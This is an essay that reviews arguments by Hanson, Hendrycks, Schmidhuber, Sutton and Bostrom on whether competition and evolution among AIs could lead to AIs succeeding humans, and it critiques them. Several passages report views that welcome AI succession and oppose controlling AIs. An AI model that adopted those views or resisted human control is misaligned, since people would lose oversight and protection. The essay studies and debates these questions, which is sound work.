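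AI could make the change much faster, though. Hanson thinks an economy of digital minds might double every few months, whereas the world economy now takes roughly 20 years to double. If doubling took three months and values changed in step with the economy, 1,000 years' worth of change would take twelve and a half years. People alive today might then have to live among AIs whose values were as foreign to them as modern values would have been to a medieval peasant. Hanson would accept this, provided the values changed about as much as human values would have changed anyway. Someone who gives more weight to the wishes of living people can reasonably reject that.

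### When too little selection is the danger

Most of the pessimists worry that selection among AIs will be strong and favour the wrong traits, whereas Hanson has recently worried that selection among human cultures has become too weak.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson distinguishes things that can compete within a culture, such as songs and gadgets, from norms that nearly all its members share. If everyone holds the same view of how many children to have, a society can't easily compare it with another. Bad shared norms disappear mainly when the cultures that hold them lose out to others. Centuries ago there were many small cultures, and famine and war removed some of those whose norms worked badly. Now there are far fewer cultures, they seldom face such dangers, and their norms change more quickly. Hanson therefore expects harmful norms to accumulate, which he calls cultural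 drift.

Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. If women have 1.4 children on average and a stable population needs 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and after four generations it is a fifth of the original size. He thinks a shrinking population would eventually bring innovation to a halt, and estimates that humanity has a little more than half a century's worth of progress left at past rates. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he expects civilisation to decline as Rome did.

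In terms of the Price equation, Hanson complains that norms now change mainly through transmission and that selection no longer corrects them. Hendrycks has the opposite worry, that selection will overpower human correction.

Strong selection among AIs therefore appeals to Hanson. Because digital minds could multiply faster than their economy, he expects their wages to fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevents it. They could then succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people who would never give capitalism more control over their own lives will let it control AIs. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or by fearing them so much that they force them to follow human culture. On this view, aligning AIs with human values has a drawback,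 because AIs that copy a drifting culture will drift with it.

A reader commenting on that post asks why people would want "more adaptive" AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. Hanson's remedy would produce cultures that are good at spreading among AIs. It might rescue innovation, but it wouldn't give humans better norms, and humans might also lose their place in the economy.

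Selection also isn't the only way to correct a mistake. Farmers can learn from a soil test that a field needs fertiliser, without waiting for the village to starve. Norms about family size are harder to fix, and several governments have spent heavily on raising birth rates with little success, so the problem Hanson raises is real. He would also like a gentler solution, and warns in the subtitle of his post *Directed Culture Trials* that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt "besides mass death and fragmentation".

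### The case for welcoming succession

Others go further than Hanson and welcome the prospect of AIs taking over from humans. Hendrycks names the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. Hendrycks's evidence about Page is second-hand, from the physicist Max Tegmark's account of an argument between Page and Elon Musk, in which Page held that setting digital minds free was "almost certain" to turn out well.

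Hendrycks quotes Schmidhuber as saying that humans will not remain the crown of creation, and that this is fine because they can still find beauty in being part of something grander. Schmidhuber made nearly the same remarks in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. He compares the arrival of AI to the origin of life. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) predicts that AIs that set their own goals will move into space, where most matter and energy are, and spread through the galaxy without us.

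Schmidhuber doesn't expect AIs to exterminate people. He told the consulting firm BCG that future AIs would be interested mainly in one another, just as people are more interested in other people than in ants, and that people don't kill ants just for being less clever. But people do destroy ants' nests when they build roads. His point about space is more reassuring. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so AIs that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. But they would start on Earth, where the factories and power stations are, and just one group of AIs with no regard for people could use what the others had spared.

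Schmidhuber's forecast is otherwise close to Hendrycks's. He thinks AIs free to choose their own goals will become cleverer than those that aren't. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says attempts to ensure only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give it their own goals. Hendrycks would treat this as a reason for treaties and regulation.

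Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, the method of training AIs by reward, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us. His reasons are that no government or shared outlook controls the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

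The last of these steps is the weakest. Among people, intelligence doesn't reliably bring power. A rich heir, for example, can employ managers much cleverer than he is. A far larger gap in intelligence might matter more, but the outcome would also depend on who owned property and who controlled the police. Even if succession is inevitable, people may be able to influence when it happens and on what terms.

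Hendrycks also quotes Sutton as calling the development of superhuman AI "beyond good and bad", but gives no source. In the interview Sutton was more moderate, saying that succession could turn out well or badly, that any change should be voluntary, and that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. He still encourages a positive attitude. The abstract of a talk by Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, which people should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves.

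A succession can hardly be both inevitable and voluntary. If 90% of people refused to hand power to AIs and the other 10% grew richer by doing so, the majority would get a future they had rejected. Sutton doesn't explain how to prevent this, and he opposes central control based on fear in his talk's abstract.

Patel objected that kinship isn't enough to make a successor welcome, since nobody would want the next generation to be Nazis, even though Nazis are human. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world and that humanity's record isn't very good. Both points are fair, but as Kulveit and colleagues argue, even people without influence are protected by being needed, and they could lose that protection under AIs.

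### Whether evolution would be good for AIs

Hendrycks thinks that people who welcome succession by AIs often mistake evolution for progress. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that makes them ill when food is plentiful, and a tendency to favour their own kin that contributes to racism. He therefore sees no reason to trust it to shape AIs well.

He also argues that haste would be unwise even for someone who cares only about filling the universe with intelligence. By his estimate, each year of delay in AI development would put at most a few galaxies out of reach. If a civilisation could eventually settle four billion galaxies and lost three for every year it waited, a century's delay would lose it 300, fewer than one in ten million. Waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of ruining the whole future by one in a million, and even someone who is "almost certain" of a good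 outcome has more doubt than that. Delay would do much more harm to people who are ill now and might have benefited from the medical advances that Schmidhuber expects.

Hendrycks thinks unrestrained evolution would be bad for AIs too. They could waste resources on attack and defence, much as trees in a forest put a great deal of wood into tall trunks to escape their neighbours' shade, although they would get the same light if they all stayed short. AIs would also find it hard to stay generous to one another, because selfish AIs would take advantage and multiply.

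The outcome matters to the AIs only if they can be better or worse off, and Hendrycks would prefer that people not build AIs that can suffer. He would also avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. Sutton would probably call this slavery. Hendrycks's two positions are compatible as long as AIs feel nothing, but if developers unknowingly created AIs that could suffer, withholding rights would leave those AIs unprotected.

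### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questioned what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading to good things because it has so far. Past success is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining planet would look back on an unbroken record of success.

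Bostrom describes two ways in which life could become more complex and lose everything of value. Both start from "uploads", copies of human minds running on computers. In one scenario, uploads compete by buying services they used to do themselves, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Those who keep doing things themselves lose out. Eventually there may be plenty of intelligent activity but nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because those that stop for music, friendship or jokes fall behind.

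Bostrom considers whether play might survive as a signal, as the peacock's tail does. Only a healthy peacock can maintain such a tail, and a mind might similarly show its abilities by spending resources on poetry. He doubts that signaling would be enough to preserve play, because an advanced mind could hire an auditor to verify its abilities, just as banks already prefer a customer's financial statements to his expensive watch.

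The first scenario depends on whether a mind can be highly capable without being conscious, which nobody knows. If every mind clever enough to run a business is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing that ability. Bostrom also acknowledges that minds roughly like ours might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, if separate modules work badly together. The success of general-purpose AI models over collections of narrow services makes this a little more likely, but it doesn't show that such models are conscious.

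Bostrom draws a different lesson from the low birth rates that worry Hanson. He says average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which is possible partly because people want fewer children than they could have. Minds that could copy themselves at will, and wanted to, would multiply until most were poor. Hanson makes the same forecast about digital minds' wages, but this isn't independent support, since Bostrom cites Hanson's work on uploads and thanks him for comments. They value the outcome differently, because Hanson sees low birth rates as a sign of failure, while Bostrom sees them as part of what makes present life good.

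Bostrom argues that conscious minds that enjoy life might be outcompeted without going extinct, surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's resources shrank towards zero. He would still call this a disaster, because the other minds would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He rejects the idea that those who win deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter, but nobody would call its victory good. This also answers Hanson's appeal to what natural selection favours. People who use contraception go against natural selection too, and few of them think they are making a mistake.

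Bostrom proposes changing what makes a mind fit, for example by having governments tax minds that outsource everything and subsidise those that live worthwhile lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind. If the policy cut its growth from 5% a year to 4%, a neighbour that started at the same size and kept growing at 5% would be 2.6 times as large after a century. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself.

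This conclusion is too strong if large countries leave small ones alone, as many do now. It is more plausible for uploads that could double in number within days, because a small lead would quickly become overwhelming. Bostrom admits that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he doesn't claim that his bleak scenarios are likely. Sutton and Hanson, who both distrust central control, could accept everything he says about competition and still prefer competition to a world government.

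### Facts and values

Imagining futures in which the facts are settled makes it easier to see where these writers disagree about values.

Suppose the AIs are conscious, and have friendships and art of their own, while humans gradually die out because they choose to have few children. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind made of neurons and one made of silicon, so his main objection would not apply. Hanson and Sutton could welcome this future. Many people would still regret it, just as they regret the death of a language even when its last speakers' grandchildren are thriving in another.

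Bostrom compares a world of brilliant AIs that feel nothing to an uninhabited one, because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth. Schmidhuber's enthusiasm for growing complexity gives him no obvious reason to object to such a world. Hanson's argument from natural selection doesn't give him one either, since descendants don't have to be conscious to count. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement.

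Nearly everyone in the debate would object if conscious, flourishing AIs took people's land and left them to starve. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Hanson has proposed insurance to protect people from sudden poverty. Here they disagree with Hendrycks mostly about how likely such an outcome is and how to prevent it.

An observer could easily tell whether people were starving, but not whether the AIs were conscious, because models trained on human writing can describe joy and grief fluently whether or not they feel anything. People might therefore hand over the world to AIs, believing that the AIs would enjoy it, and have no way of finding out that they were wrong.
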